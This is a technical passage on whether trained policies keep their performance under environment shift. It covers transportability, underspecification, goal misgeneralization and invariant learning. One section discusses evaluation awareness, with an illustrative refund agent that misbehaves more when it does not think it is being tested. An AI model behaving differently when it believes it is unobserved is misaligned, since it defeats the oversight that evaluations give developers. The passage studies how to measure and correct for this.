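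If developers searched only the four policies whose returns they can compute, they would choose the sensor-following policy, which would still return 0.8 in deployment. But it would be the best policy only if the marker's reliability, q, were between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8, following the marker is better. Below 0.2, it is better to do the opposite of what the marker indicates, which earns 1 − q. Knowing that q is below 0.7 is enough to prefer the sensor to the marker, but not enough to show that the sensor-following policy is the best of all 16.

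A search also tends to select policies whose estimated returns are too high. Suppose 100 policies all have a true return of 0.5, and the developers estimate each one from 100 separate runs that end in success or failure. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard error of 0.05. But the highest of the 100 estimates is about 0.62 on average, because the developers pick it for being high. With 10,000 policies, it would be about 0.69. The estimate of a single causal effect chosen in advance does not have this bias.

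A shift can make this worse. If only 5 of 1,000 training runs began on rough ground but 60 per cent of deployment runs will, those five runs will carry 60 per cent of the weight in the reweighted estimate. A policy that happened to do well in them will look excellent. Liao and colleagues similarly note that direct optimization can exploit estimation errors in situations the data cover poorly.

Estimating the winning policy's return more carefully can correct the estimate, but it won't fix a bad choice of policy. To choose well, the search has to account for how uncertain each policy's estimated return is.

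### Learning a policy from several flawed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, developers train a policy on existing records and can't try new actions. Liao and colleagues combine this with transportability. In the case they study, the records come from several environments, none of which matches deployment, and omit something that influenced both the recorded actions and their results. They start with single-step decisions.

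They avoid the need for a formula per policy by identifying one function, the expected reward in deployment for each situation and action:

g*(a, x) = E*[Y | x, do(a)]

Here x is what the policy will observe. Any policy that uses only x has a return equal to the average of g* over the situations in deployment and the actions the policy chooses in them. We can therefore rank all these policies once we know g*. Evaluating a policy that also used another input would require a more detailed function.

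**Combining the sources.** Suppose a company wants a forklift controller for a new warehouse and has records of human drivers from two others. Driving slowly always earns 6. Driving fast earns 10 on a dry floor, but its reward on a wet floor depends on the loads. The controller can't sense whether the floor is wet. In these invented numbers, the first warehouse has the same loads as the new one, and the second has the same share of wet floors:

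| Environment | Wet floors | Fast on a wet floor | Fast on average | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warehouse | 10% | 0 | 9.0 | 6 |
| Second warehouse | 60% | 8 | 8.8 | 6 |
| New warehouse | 60% | 0 | 4.0 | 6 |

Driving fast is better in both sources, and it would also look better in their pooled records. In the new warehouse it is worse. No vote among the source environments would reveal this, but the right combination of their mechanisms does. With W for the condition of the floor, the formula is

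g*(a, x) = Σ_w E¹[Y | x, do(w, a)] P²(w | x)

where the superscripts refer to the two warehouses. The rewards come from the first and the floor conditions from the second.

**Removing the hidden confounding.** The term from the first warehouse contains interventions, but the records cover only what drivers chose to do. Such records can reverse a ranking even without any shift. In an example from Park and Lee, physicians give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients, who would not recover with either treatment, and a second treatment to everyone else. If 40 per cent of the whole population would recover when everyone gets the first treatment, and 20 per cent when everyone gets the second, the recorded recovery rates are 0 per cent for the first and 25 per cent for the second.

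Liao and colleagues use instruments to correct for this. An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action but affects the reward in no other way and is unrelated to the hidden causes. Suppose forklift drivers choose their speed partly by looking at how fragile a load is, which nobody records. Two dispatchers work randomly assigned shifts, and one of them urges drivers to hurry. On dry floors, drivers go fast 70 per cent of the time under this dispatcher and earn 8.8 on average. Under the other they go fast 30 per cent of the time and earn 7.2. If fragility changes the reward by the same amount at either speed, then

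0.7 × fast + 0.3 × slow = 8.8

0.3 × fast + 0.7 × slow = 7.2

The solution is 10 for fast and 6 for slow. Fragility does not affect the solution because both dispatchers get the same mix of loads. A direct comparison of fast and slow trips would be wrong if drivers took fragile loads more slowly.

The general method solves equations like these for whole functions. If hidden causes affect both the floor's condition and the driver's choice, the analyst needs instruments that vary the two independently. The instruments must also vary enough to rule out every wrong function, an assumption called completeness. With only one dispatcher, for example, the analyst would have one equation and two unknowns.

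The problem becomes harder if the action affects W, as when fast driving spills liquid on the floor. The second warehouse's records of wet floors are then confounded too. Liao and colleagues handle this case with proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden causes. They look for a function of the proxies whose average reproduces the effect of the action, so they don't have to measure the hidden causes. This requires further independence and completeness assumptions, and the data alone generally can't confirm all of them.

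With finite data, many functions satisfy the equations approximately. The method scores each candidate by its largest violation on any test. To allow for estimation error, it keeps every candidate whose score is close enough to the best one. With a suitable cutoff, this confidence set contains the true function, or the best available approximation to it, with high probability.

**Choosing by the worst case.** Finally, the method evaluates each policy under every reward function g that remains in the confidence set C. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value:

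π̂ = argmax_π min_{g ∈ C} v(g, π)

Here v(g, π) is the return that π would have if g were the true function. This rule, known as pessimism, counters the tendency to select overestimated policies. Suppose one policy has an estimated success rate of 0.60 from 1,000 cases and another has 0.70 from 10 cases. The lower ends of their approximate 95 per cent intervals are 0.57 and 0.42, so the rule chooses the first policy. The second may be better, but 10 cases are weak evidence of that.

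### What the worst-case choice guarantees

Liao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the chosen policy's return can fall below that of the best policy in the set they search. If the candidate functions are bounded and linear in a fixed number of known features, this limit shrinks at the rate N^(−1/2), where N is the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The limit also depends on how well the functions can approximate the truth, how far the sources differ from deployment and how well the records cover the relevant situations. The paper's numerical experiments support the method.

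More data shrink the confidence set only because the assumptions identify g*. If a return is only partially transportable, its interval stays wide however large the training dataset becomes. Developers can still choose the policy with the best worst case, but it may never approach the best policy. Suppose they know only that the marker's reliability, q, lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Following the sensor returns 0.8, so they can't tell which policy is better, but by the worst case they would follow the sensor, since following the marker could return only 0.6. This choice is reasonable because it returns at most 0.1 less than following the marker, when q is 0.9, while following the marker could return 0.2 less than following the sensor.

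For agents that act many times, the method needs instruments at every step and stronger assumptions about the environment. One source must have the right transitions and rewards given the side variable W, and the other must have the right distribution of W in each state. The instruments then identify only the average next state for each state and action, which is not enough to compute a long-run return. For example, a robot that always moves one metre and a robot that moves zero or two metres with equal probability have the same average position, but only the second can fall off a ledge 1.5 metres away.

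Liao and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the next state varies around its average according to a normal distribution with a known spread. The average then determines every probability, so the method can search for the policy with the best worst-case return across the environments that remain plausible. The assumption may suit small errors in movement, but not a warehouse robot that usually stays upright and occasionally slips, because its next state falls into two separate clusters. Its developers would need another way to learn the full transition probabilities before they could rely on the ranking.

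## What changes when a policy is the product of optimization?

In its autonomous driving example, *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* lists "control policies over abstract states" among the quantities that transfer directly from a simulator to real roads. An abstract state is a short description of the situation, such as the car's speed and the curve of the road ahead. Separate perception software extracts this description from camera images and, according to the survey, still needs calibration on real roads.

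The survey's own transport formula doesn't establish this, because no policy appears in it. The formula gives the distribution of the next state and reward after do(action), so it transports the environment's response. Developers can copy a policy without a theorem, but they want to know whether the copy will earn the same return in the new environment, or at least remain the best choice.

The best action in each abstract state stays the same across the two environments if the state contains everything that affects what happens next and has the same meaning in both, and if no selection node points to the transition or reward mechanisms. These conditions are hard to meet. The survey imagines a car that learns to drive in sunny California and then moves to overcast Seattle, where wet roads offer less grip. If the abstract state leaves out grip, the same speed and curve lead to different next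 states in Seattle, so the transition needs a selection node. For the learned policy to remain optimal, training must also have found the best action in every state that occurs in Seattle.

A policy and a mechanism of the environment have different origins, so they should not be treated alike. A car responds to its steering wheel the same way whether or not anyone studies it, and an analyst can estimate that response more accurately with more data. Training a policy does not estimate such a relationship. It tries variations and keeps those that raise the return, so it selects the policy only for its high return in the training environment. Policies with the same return there can behave very differently in other environments.

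### Training favors whatever predicts reward

An analyst transferring a result to a new environment uses the selection diagram to choose variables that avoid the marked mechanisms. In the two-cue example, the analyst would rely on the sensor and ignore the marker unless someone can measure the marker's reliability in deployment. A training algorithm has no such diagram. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, let the agent try actions and raise the probability of those that earned more reward than average in similar situations.

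The effect on the two-cue agent is easy to calculate. Let s be the sensor's reliability, q the marker's, and λ the probability that the agent follows the marker when the cues disagree. When they agree, it goes where both point. Both cues are right with probability sq, only the marker is right with probability (1 − s)q, and only the sensor is right with probability s(1 − q). The return is therefore

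sq + λ(1 − s)q + (1 − λ)s(1 − q) = s + λ(q − s)

In training, s is 0.8 and q is 0.95, so the return is 0.8 + 0.15λ. Because the return rises with λ, training pushes λ towards 1. In deployment, q is 0.5 and the return is 0.8 − 0.3λ, so moving fully from the sensor to the marker, which gains 0.15 in training, loses 0.3.

The algorithm is working correctly here, because following the marker is the best policy in training. If the marker's reliability stayed at 0.95, an agent that ignored it would lose 0.15 per round guarding against a change that didn't happen.

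*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar case from a study of a neural network that diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. The network relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The doctors may have used information that isn't in the photographs, in which case the most accurate predictor in training has to use the ink. In deployment, the network would help make the diagnosis, before anyone had drawn the marks. The driving agent in California could similarly learn to accelerate under a blue sky, because it trained mostly in clear weather.

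An agent can also create misleading correlations through its own behavior, which the survey calls policy confounding. Suppose a warehouse robot always takes the same route, on which it passes a red door just before a steep ramp. The door predicts the ramp perfectly, so the robot can learn to slow down at the door without using its tilt sensor. If it had tried another route, it would have had evidence that the two are unrelated. If the robot starts from a different loading bay in deployment, it may reach the ramp without passing the door and go down too fast. Only the initial state needs a selection node, because neither the door nor the ramp has changed.

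### The policy depends on the training environment

In an ordinary selection diagram, each selection node concerns one variable's mechanism, and a difference in one mechanism implies nothing about the others. This fits physical mechanisms fairly well, since a more slippery floor doesn't change how a camera works. A trained policy is different because it was optimized for the mechanisms present during training.

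*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a notation for this dependence in which each variable has a second node for its mechanism. The marker M has a mechanism node, M̃, with an arrow into M. A selection node would have the same arrow, but the value of M̃ is the mechanism itself, such as a reliability of 0.95. The notation also allows arrows between mechanism nodes. An arrow from M̃ to Ã, the mechanism node of the action, means that changing how the marker works would change the policy that the agent ends up with.

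Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but ice sends it the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left finds it with probability 0.3. Suppose someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10 per cent of the time. A mouse that can learn about the change over repeated trials switches to the left and still succeeds 70 per cent of the time. One that keeps going right succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If the ice also changed, so that it sent the mouse the wrong way three-quarters of the time, going right would be best again. The best policy depends on the two mechanisms jointly, and an analyst who looked at only one of them could draw the wrong conclusion.

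Kenton and colleagues distinguish a pre-policy intervention, which comes before the agent settles on a policy and can influence it, from a post-policy intervention, which comes too late to do so. Editing a simulator before training is a pre-policy intervention. For a frozen policy, the move to a changed deployment environment is a post-policy one. In the two-cue example, with the sensor's reliability at 0.8, the results differ as follows:

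| Marker's reliability in deployment | Return of the frozen marker-following policy | Return of the best policy after retraining there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The frozen policy and the retrained one also need different diagrams. The frozen policy's diagram has only one selection node, which points at the marker. An analyst who compares two agents, each trained in its own environment, needs a second selection node on the action, because the agents may follow different rules. The second node depends on the first, because the marker's changed reliability makes the rules differ. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that arrows between mechanisms violate the usual assumption that mechanisms are independent, and they adopt a weaker version of that assumption.

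Confusing the two comparisons can make a system look more robust than it is. Suppose developers build ten simulators that differ in the marker's reliability, train a new agent in each, and find that every agent earns at least 0.8. This shows that the training method works across that range of reliability, but not that any one agent would do well in the other nine simulators.

Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction when they define an agent as, roughly, a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. An existing thermostat will not adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Only the thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent. They say the same of reinforcement learning, where the training process generally qualifies but the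 frozen policy generally doesn't. A policy with memory can be an exception if it learned during training to respond to changed conditions.

A policy can even depend on mechanisms that seem unconnected to its reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make content recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than for actual clicks, so that they gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. In the ordinary causal graph, changes in those opinions have no effect on the reward. But developers usually fit the user model to records of how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people had reacted differently, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce a different policy. A recommender trained on one country's users therefore still depends on how those users reacted when it is deployed in another country, although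 the graph has no arrow showing this dependence.

### When training leaves the policy's behavior open

So far, training has clearly favored one policy, but it may also fail to distinguish between policies. Suppose both cues were perfect in training, so that s = q = 1. The agent's return, s + λ(q − s), is then 1 for every value of λ. The cues never disagree, so what the agent would do if they did has no effect on its return.

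In deployment, suppose the sensor is still perfect but the marker's reliability falls to q. The return is then

1 − λ(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, an agent that always follows the sensor when the cues disagree still has a return of 1. An agent that chooses between the cues at random has a return of 0.75, and one that always follows the marker has a return of 0.5. All three had perfect returns in training, and additional training runs, however many, would not have distinguished them.

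Developers can find λ by running the network on inputs they construct, such as a sensor reading that points left and a marker that points right. Many networks output a probability for each action, which gives λ directly. If the developers can see only the chosen actions, they can estimate λ to within about 0.03 from 1,000 trials. They don't need access to the deployment environment, because λ is a property of the network. They would need that access to learn the penalty for a wrong choice.

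Constructing the right input is easy with two cues that each point left or right. It is much harder when the input is a camera image or a long document, because the developers first have to think of which features might stop occurring together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the best-known example, a video game in which an agent receives a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, collecting the coin coincides with reaching the end of the level, and the agent learns to head for the end. Someone who suspects this can test it by moving the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives an example that is harder to notice, in which engineers train an agent to label computer code. Even if every training label is correct, the agent might learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. The two rules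 agree throughout training but differ on adversarial code, which can mislead the engineer.

Nearly perfect cues cause almost the same problem. If the sensor is perfect and the marker is wrong once in 1,000 training rounds, always following the marker reduces the return by only a thousandth. Training algorithms only approximately maximize the return, so they may stop before removing a loss this small. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly explains that an agent can end up pursuing a proxy goal because the layouts in which the proxy fails are too rare in training to have much influence.

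### Evidence from retraining the same system

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training environment. In 2020 they tested for this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, varying only choices that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights. They then gave the models stress tests, inputs designed to examine a particular aspect of behavior. In every application, models that did equally well in the training environment performed differently on the stress tests.

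We can distinguish underspecification from a training environment that rewards the wrong cue by checking whether the models disagree. If the skin-lesion network relies on ink because ink makes it more accurate, a second network trained with a different seed should rely on ink too. In the two-cue example, ten agents trained with the sensor at 0.8 and the marker at 0.95 should all follow the marker. With two perfect cues, they could learn ten different values of λ. D'Amour and colleagues compare this second situation to a lack of positivity, since the training data don't contain the cases where the rules differ.

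These experiments used predictive models, but Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found the same effect in policies that act over many steps (*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). Their simulated taxi has to complete five passenger jobs without running out of fuel. They computed an optimal policy and trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, changing only the random seed. They then analyzed the networks with a model checker, a program that computes every situation a policy can reach and the exact probability of each outcome, instead of sampling test runs. By this standard, 82 of the 100 networks behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

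Gross and colleagues then took five networks that behaved identically but differed in how much weight they gave to inputs such as fuel and position. They increased the number of jobs, which put the taxi in situations where it had finished five jobs and still had work to do. The table gives each network's probability of completing all the jobs:

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
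| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

With seven jobs, the networks' probability of success ranges from 0 to 1. No test in the original environment could have shown which network to deploy, because the model checker had established that they behave identically there. The evidence is limited to one small environment and to networks trained by imitation, not reinforcement.

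Behavior that training does not determine is not necessarily random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross. Some agents had the same goal object throughout training, and others had a second one in a later stage. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs, many with colors or shapes the agent had never had as a goal, so its training rewards did not determine what it should choose.

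The choices were still consistent. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects for that agent, then used the scores to predict the rest. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the agent more often chose the object with the higher score. Shape usually mattered more than color. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

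Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose that the target is 4 and that all features learn equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already supplies 2 of the 4, so training adds 1 to red and 1 to diamond. The agent now values crosses at 2 and diamonds at 1. If the order of the two stages were reversed, it would value diamonds at 2 and crosses at 1. Both agents would pursue both training goals, but they would choose differently between a blue cross and a blue diamond.

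In the full model, agents can learn some features faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences. All the agents had the same kind of network and learned in simple mazes, with one seed for each training history. Even so, the results suggest that a developer who can't identify λ from the training returns may be able to learn something about it from the training history.

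### Observations that reveal the environment

A policy may also receive information about which environment it is in. Suppose the light is always dim in the two-cue training room and always bright in deployment. The diagram now has a path S → light → action. The policy can contain one rule for dim light and another for bright light, and only the first affects training returns.

This affects tests on constructed inputs too. Suppose an agent follows the sensor in dim light and the marker in bright light. If the developers test it in the dim training room with cues that disagree, they will find that λ is 0 and, with a perfect sensor, predict a return of 1 in deployment. The actual return will be q, because deployment is brightly lit. Repeating the test in bright light would give the right value, but the developers would first have to realize that the light might matter.

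For language models, the best-studied version of this problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Developers test a model in staged situations to predict how it will behave with real users, so the tests play the role of the training environment in a transport problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to measure awareness. Researchers can ask the model whether a situation is a test, or count how often it mentions being tested without being asked. A model can recognize a test from an unrealistic environment, such as a fake file system, or from the task itself. Signs in the task may be unavoidable, because many of the risks the institute tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably aren't using the models for yet.

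*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 language models directly whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use, and found that frontier models told them apart well above chance. The four open-source models had AUROC scores between 0.78 and 0.81. A score of 0.8 means that, given one random transcript of each kind, a model rates the evaluation transcript as more likely to be an evaluation 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

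These measurements establish the first arrow in S → observation → action, but not the second. A model may be able to identify a test and still act in the same way. If it does act differently, the test results can be badly off. Suppose a refund agent approves 1 per cent of improper requests when it takes the situation for a test and 10 per cent when it doesn't. It recognizes 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 20 per cent of real requests for tests. The results are then

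tests: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

deployment: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%

If the developers knew in each case whether the model took the situation for a test, they could correct for this as they would for age in the Los Angeles trial. Write F for the model's judgment. If the requests are otherwise alike, F is S-admissible, and

P*(approve) = Σ_f P(approve | f) P*(f)

F is difficult to measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, except in tests of attempts to bypass its safeguards, the model Beam mentioned being evaluated about as often in safety evaluations as on deployment prompts. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. Suppose the refund agent mentions its suspicion in only half the tests it recognizes. Its developers would record a 4 per cent approval rate for the tests in which it said nothing, because those tests include both cases it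 recognized and cases it didn't. If they used what it says in place of F, they would predict a rate of 3.7 per cent in deployment, less than half the true rate.

The error can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because both changed, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier sabotage was a response to unrealistic tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that such evaluations can still be informative if developers limit the claims they base on them. The 2.8 per cent figure, for example, describes the refund agent only in situations that it takes for tests 80 per cent of the time.

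### The transport formula for a fixed policy

A defender of transportability theory can reasonably reply that Correa and Bareinboim's theorem for soft interventions places no condition on how a policy was produced. The policy appears in the theorem only as the probability of each action given the policy's inputs. Once the policy is fixed and the developers can query it, the same formula gives its return, whether an engineer wrote it by hand or an algorithm selected it from billions of candidates for its training score.

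The two-cue calculations support this. With a perfect sensor, the return in deployment is 1 − λ(1 − q). The developers get λ from the program and q from deployment data, and the formula is correct even if the agent acquired its λ by accident. The theorem also holds for an agent that changes its behavior in bright light, but the diagram has to include the light, and the developers have to measure λ in bright light.

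Optimization affects what developers can assume about a policy before they query it. An analyst who designs a decision rule knows which inputs it uses and why. With a trained policy, someone has to find this out, and the safest starting assumption is that the policy may respond to any input it receives. The findings apply only to that policy, so if the developers retrain the agent, even if only the seed changes, they have to query the new version before reusing the formula. Until training finishes, there is no fixed policy to put into the formula, so they can predict at most a range or an average over the policies that training might produce.

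Nobody can list a language model's action probabilities for every possible input, but developers can sample inputs from deployment and have the model respond to them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* describes one such method, which takes the opening parts of real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next response. Rates of evaluation awareness were close to those in real traffic, as one would expect with real inputs.

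This method works best for a single response. In a longer task, the new model's first action affects what it sees next, but the recorded conversation shows only how the user reacted to the old model. If a new refund agent starts by asking for a receipt, it will soon be in conversations that the old logs don't contain. To evaluate its later steps, the developers have to estimate or measure how customers respond to the request, which is a mechanism of the environment.

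## Can training produce a policy that transports?

In the two-cue example, the agent learns to follow the marker because that earns more in training, even though a policy of following the sensor would keep its return after the shift. Developers who expect the marker to change can alter the training to favor the sensor, or so that the agent learns to respond to the marker's current reliability.

### Learning from several training environments

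Developers with several training environments can look for inputs whose relation to the reward is the same in all of them. *Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) develops this approach for one-step decisions in which the agent sees only some of the variables. The mechanisms of the observed and hidden variables may differ between environments, but the reward's mechanism must stay the same. The paper's graph has a single environment node with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism varies, much like a selection diagram for more than two environments.

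Their main example has a hidden variable U and two observed ones:

X₁ = γU + noise

X₂ = α + noise

The numbers γ and α depend on the environment. One of the two actions earns β₁X₂ + U on average and the other earns β₂X₂ − U, so the better choice depends partly on U, and X₁ gives the agent information about U. If γ is 1 in training, a high X₁ suggests a high U and favors the first action. If γ is −1 in deployment, a high X₁ favors the second action instead, so the trained policy's use of X₁ lowers its reward. The change in α is harmless because X₂ affects the reward in the same way in every environment.

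Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of observed variables d-invariant if it d-separates the environment node from the reward in the graph where only variables from that set point into the action. They relate this condition to S-admissibility. In the two-cue example, the sensor alone is d-invariant, but any set that includes the marker is not, because conditioning on the marker opens the path S → M ← K → Y.

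If a policy's only inputs are a d-invariant set of variables, its expected reward given those variables is the same in every environment. The best action for each combination of their values is therefore also the same. So among policies with these inputs, the one that performs best in training also performs best in deployment.

An analyst with a selection diagram could have reached the same conclusion about the sensor without any data. Saengkyongam and colleagues don't assume a known graph or a list of the mechanisms that differ, but they do assume that any invariance found across the training environments also holds in deployment. They look for the policy with the highest worst-case return over a class of environments, whereas transportability theory is used to compute a quantity for one particular deployment environment. An analyst who can measure the marker in deployment, and finds it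 still 95 per cent reliable, will use it, but the invariant policy ignores it regardless.

The assumption about deployment fails if the training environments are too similar. If the marker is right 95 per cent of the time in all of them, comparing them cannot show that it is less stable than the sensor, so the method will keep it.

### Testing for invariance in logged data

For each candidate set of inputs, the method tests whether the reward, given those inputs, has the same distribution in every training environment. Logged data complicates the test because the agent that produced it may have chosen its actions using other inputs.

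Suppose the marker's reliability is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.75 in another. The logging agent goes where the marker points in 90 per cent of rounds and the other way in the remaining 10 per cent. Its success rates are

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

These rates are the same whichever way the sensor points. Someone running a direct test would therefore conclude that the reward given the sensor differs between environments, and wrongly reject the sensor. The difference comes from the logged actions, which depended on the marker.

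Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the logs so that they resemble the records of a policy that uses only the candidate set. Each record's weight is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy follows the sensor, the weight is zero for rounds in which the agent went against the sensor. For the other rounds, it is 1/0.9 if the marker matched the sensor and 1/0.1 if it didn't. The success rate in the resampled data is 0.8 in both environments, so the sensor passes. For a policy that follows the marker, the rates are 0.95 and 0.75, so the marker fails.

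The test fits one model to the pooled data to predict the reward, then checks whether the prediction errors are centered on the same value in each environment. The method fits a policy for each set that passes, estimates each policy's return, and keeps the policy with the highest estimate. With d variables, there are 2^d sets to test. For larger problems, the paper suggests removing variables that don't help predict the reward, or changing the set one variable at a time.

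A set can also pass because there are too few data to show a difference. In simulations based on the example with X₁ and X₂, the method used between 1,000 and 81,000 rounds. With more rounds, it rejected the wrong sets more often and usually kept X₂. Spreading the same number of rounds over more environments also made the test more sensitive.

### When ignoring a cue is the best choice

Training for invariance is unnecessary if the agent observes everything relevant. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that in that case developers can pool the data from all the environments and maximize the return in the ordinary way. An agent that could see the prize, for example, would go to it without needing the marker. Invariance matters when something relevant is hidden, because the agent then has to rely on clues whose meaning may change.

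When some variables are hidden, ignoring a changeable clue can lower the return. If the marker's reliability in deployment never falls below 0.85, following it beats following the sensor in every possible environment. The best invariant policy has the highest worst-case return of all policies only if the range of possible environments is wide enough. The paper's condition on this range is that, for every environment, there is another in which the observed variables have the same distribution but the changeable clues are unrelated to the hidden causes. The paper also assumes that every hidden variable directly affects the reward.

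In the two-cue example, one possible environment with a useless marker is enough. No policy can earn more than 0.8 there, and the sensor-following policy earns 0.8 everywhere, so no policy has a better worst case. (The example doesn't meet the paper's condition exactly, since a useless marker also agrees with the sensor less often.)

If the wider condition fails, there is still a weaker guarantee that the best invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action. For the two-cue agent, this means the policy scores at least 0.5.

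### Evidence from warfarin and a balancing task

Saengkyongam and colleagues tried the method on records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. They grouped 21 research centers into four environments that roughly correspond to continents. A policy chose a low, medium or high dose, and its reward depended on how far that dose was from the patient's known best dose. They trained on three environments and tested on the fourth, holding out each environment in turn.

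The invariant method did about as well as two ordinary methods, one using all ten patient variables and the other using whichever variables gave the highest return in training. The environments may not have differed enough for invariance to matter. The researchers then made the problem harder by adding the kind of shift the invariant method was designed for. They removed two genetic variables and added a predictor built from them, whose relation to them changed between environments. The invariant method then achieved higher returns than the ordinary ones in most tests. With the third environment held out, however, it failed to discard the unstable predictor, possibly because the predictor varied too little among the other three.

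A more recent comparison, in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, uses a simulated cart that has to keep a pole upright. The agent receives four physical measurements and eight extra inputs, which indicate the right action in training but are pure noise in the test. The survey compares PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a "causal" version of it:

| Pole | Plain PPO, training | Plain PPO, test | Causal PPO, training | Causal PPO, test |
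|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 416 | 15 | 500 | 500 |
| Long | 460 | 23 | 487 | 487 |
| Heavy | 490 | 14 | 346 | 347 |

The difference on the test is large, but the researchers gave the causal agent only the four physical measurements, so the experiment measures how much it helps to know which inputs to drop, not whether an algorithm can find them. Dropping inputs may also lower performance in training, where the causal agent scored 144 points less than the plain one with the heavy pole. The survey's main measure, the share of the performance drop that a method avoids, is 99.8 per cent in this case because it doesn't include that loss.

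### Varying the marker during training

In domain randomization, developers train the agent on situations drawn from a fixed, usually wide distribution, without having to choose the inputs. For example, they might give the simulator's floor a different friction in each run. In terms of the selection diagram, they vary a marked mechanism during training and hope that the agent stops depending on the mechanism's exact form.

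Suppose they vary the marker's reliability from round to round, and the agent can't tell what it is in any given round. As before, let λ be the probability that the agent follows the marker when the cues disagree. Its average return depends on the reliability only through the average, q̄:

0.8 + λ(q̄ − 0.8)

Training therefore pushes λ towards 1 whenever q̄ is above 0.8, however much the reliability varies. If half the rounds have a reliability of 0.95 and half have 0.75, the average is 0.85 and the agent still learns to follow the marker. Its return at a reliability of 0.5 is 0.5, the same as if the developers had not varied the reliability.

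The learned policy changes only if the marker's average reliability in training falls below 0.8. If training mixes reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.5, the marker must be useless, with a reliability of 0.5, in more than a third of rounds. Given enough rounds, the invariance test rejects the marker even if the reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.75, because it detects variation in reliability rather than a low average.

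Which variations to include in training is also a question for agents that learn from images. According to *VIGOR* (2026), invariant methods that plan with a learned model usually need to see visual distractions during training or adapt during deployment. VIGOR instead trains on clean images, which it alters to create the variation.

### Minimax regret

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines randomized training when the agent might learn a proxy goal. It calls each version of the environment a level. In its first example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese.

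A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than a chosen amount C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment.

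Training for the highest average return may not rule out the proxy goal if α is small. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at such a policy. For example, if α and ε are both 0.01, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, but it can lose more than 0.5 in deployment if every level there is distinguishing and C is 0.5. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible but doesn't establish whether training will produce it.

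The proposed alternative minimizes the policy's largest regret on any level, where regret is the best possible return on that level minus the policy's own. During training, an adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent has high regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep placing it away from the corner.

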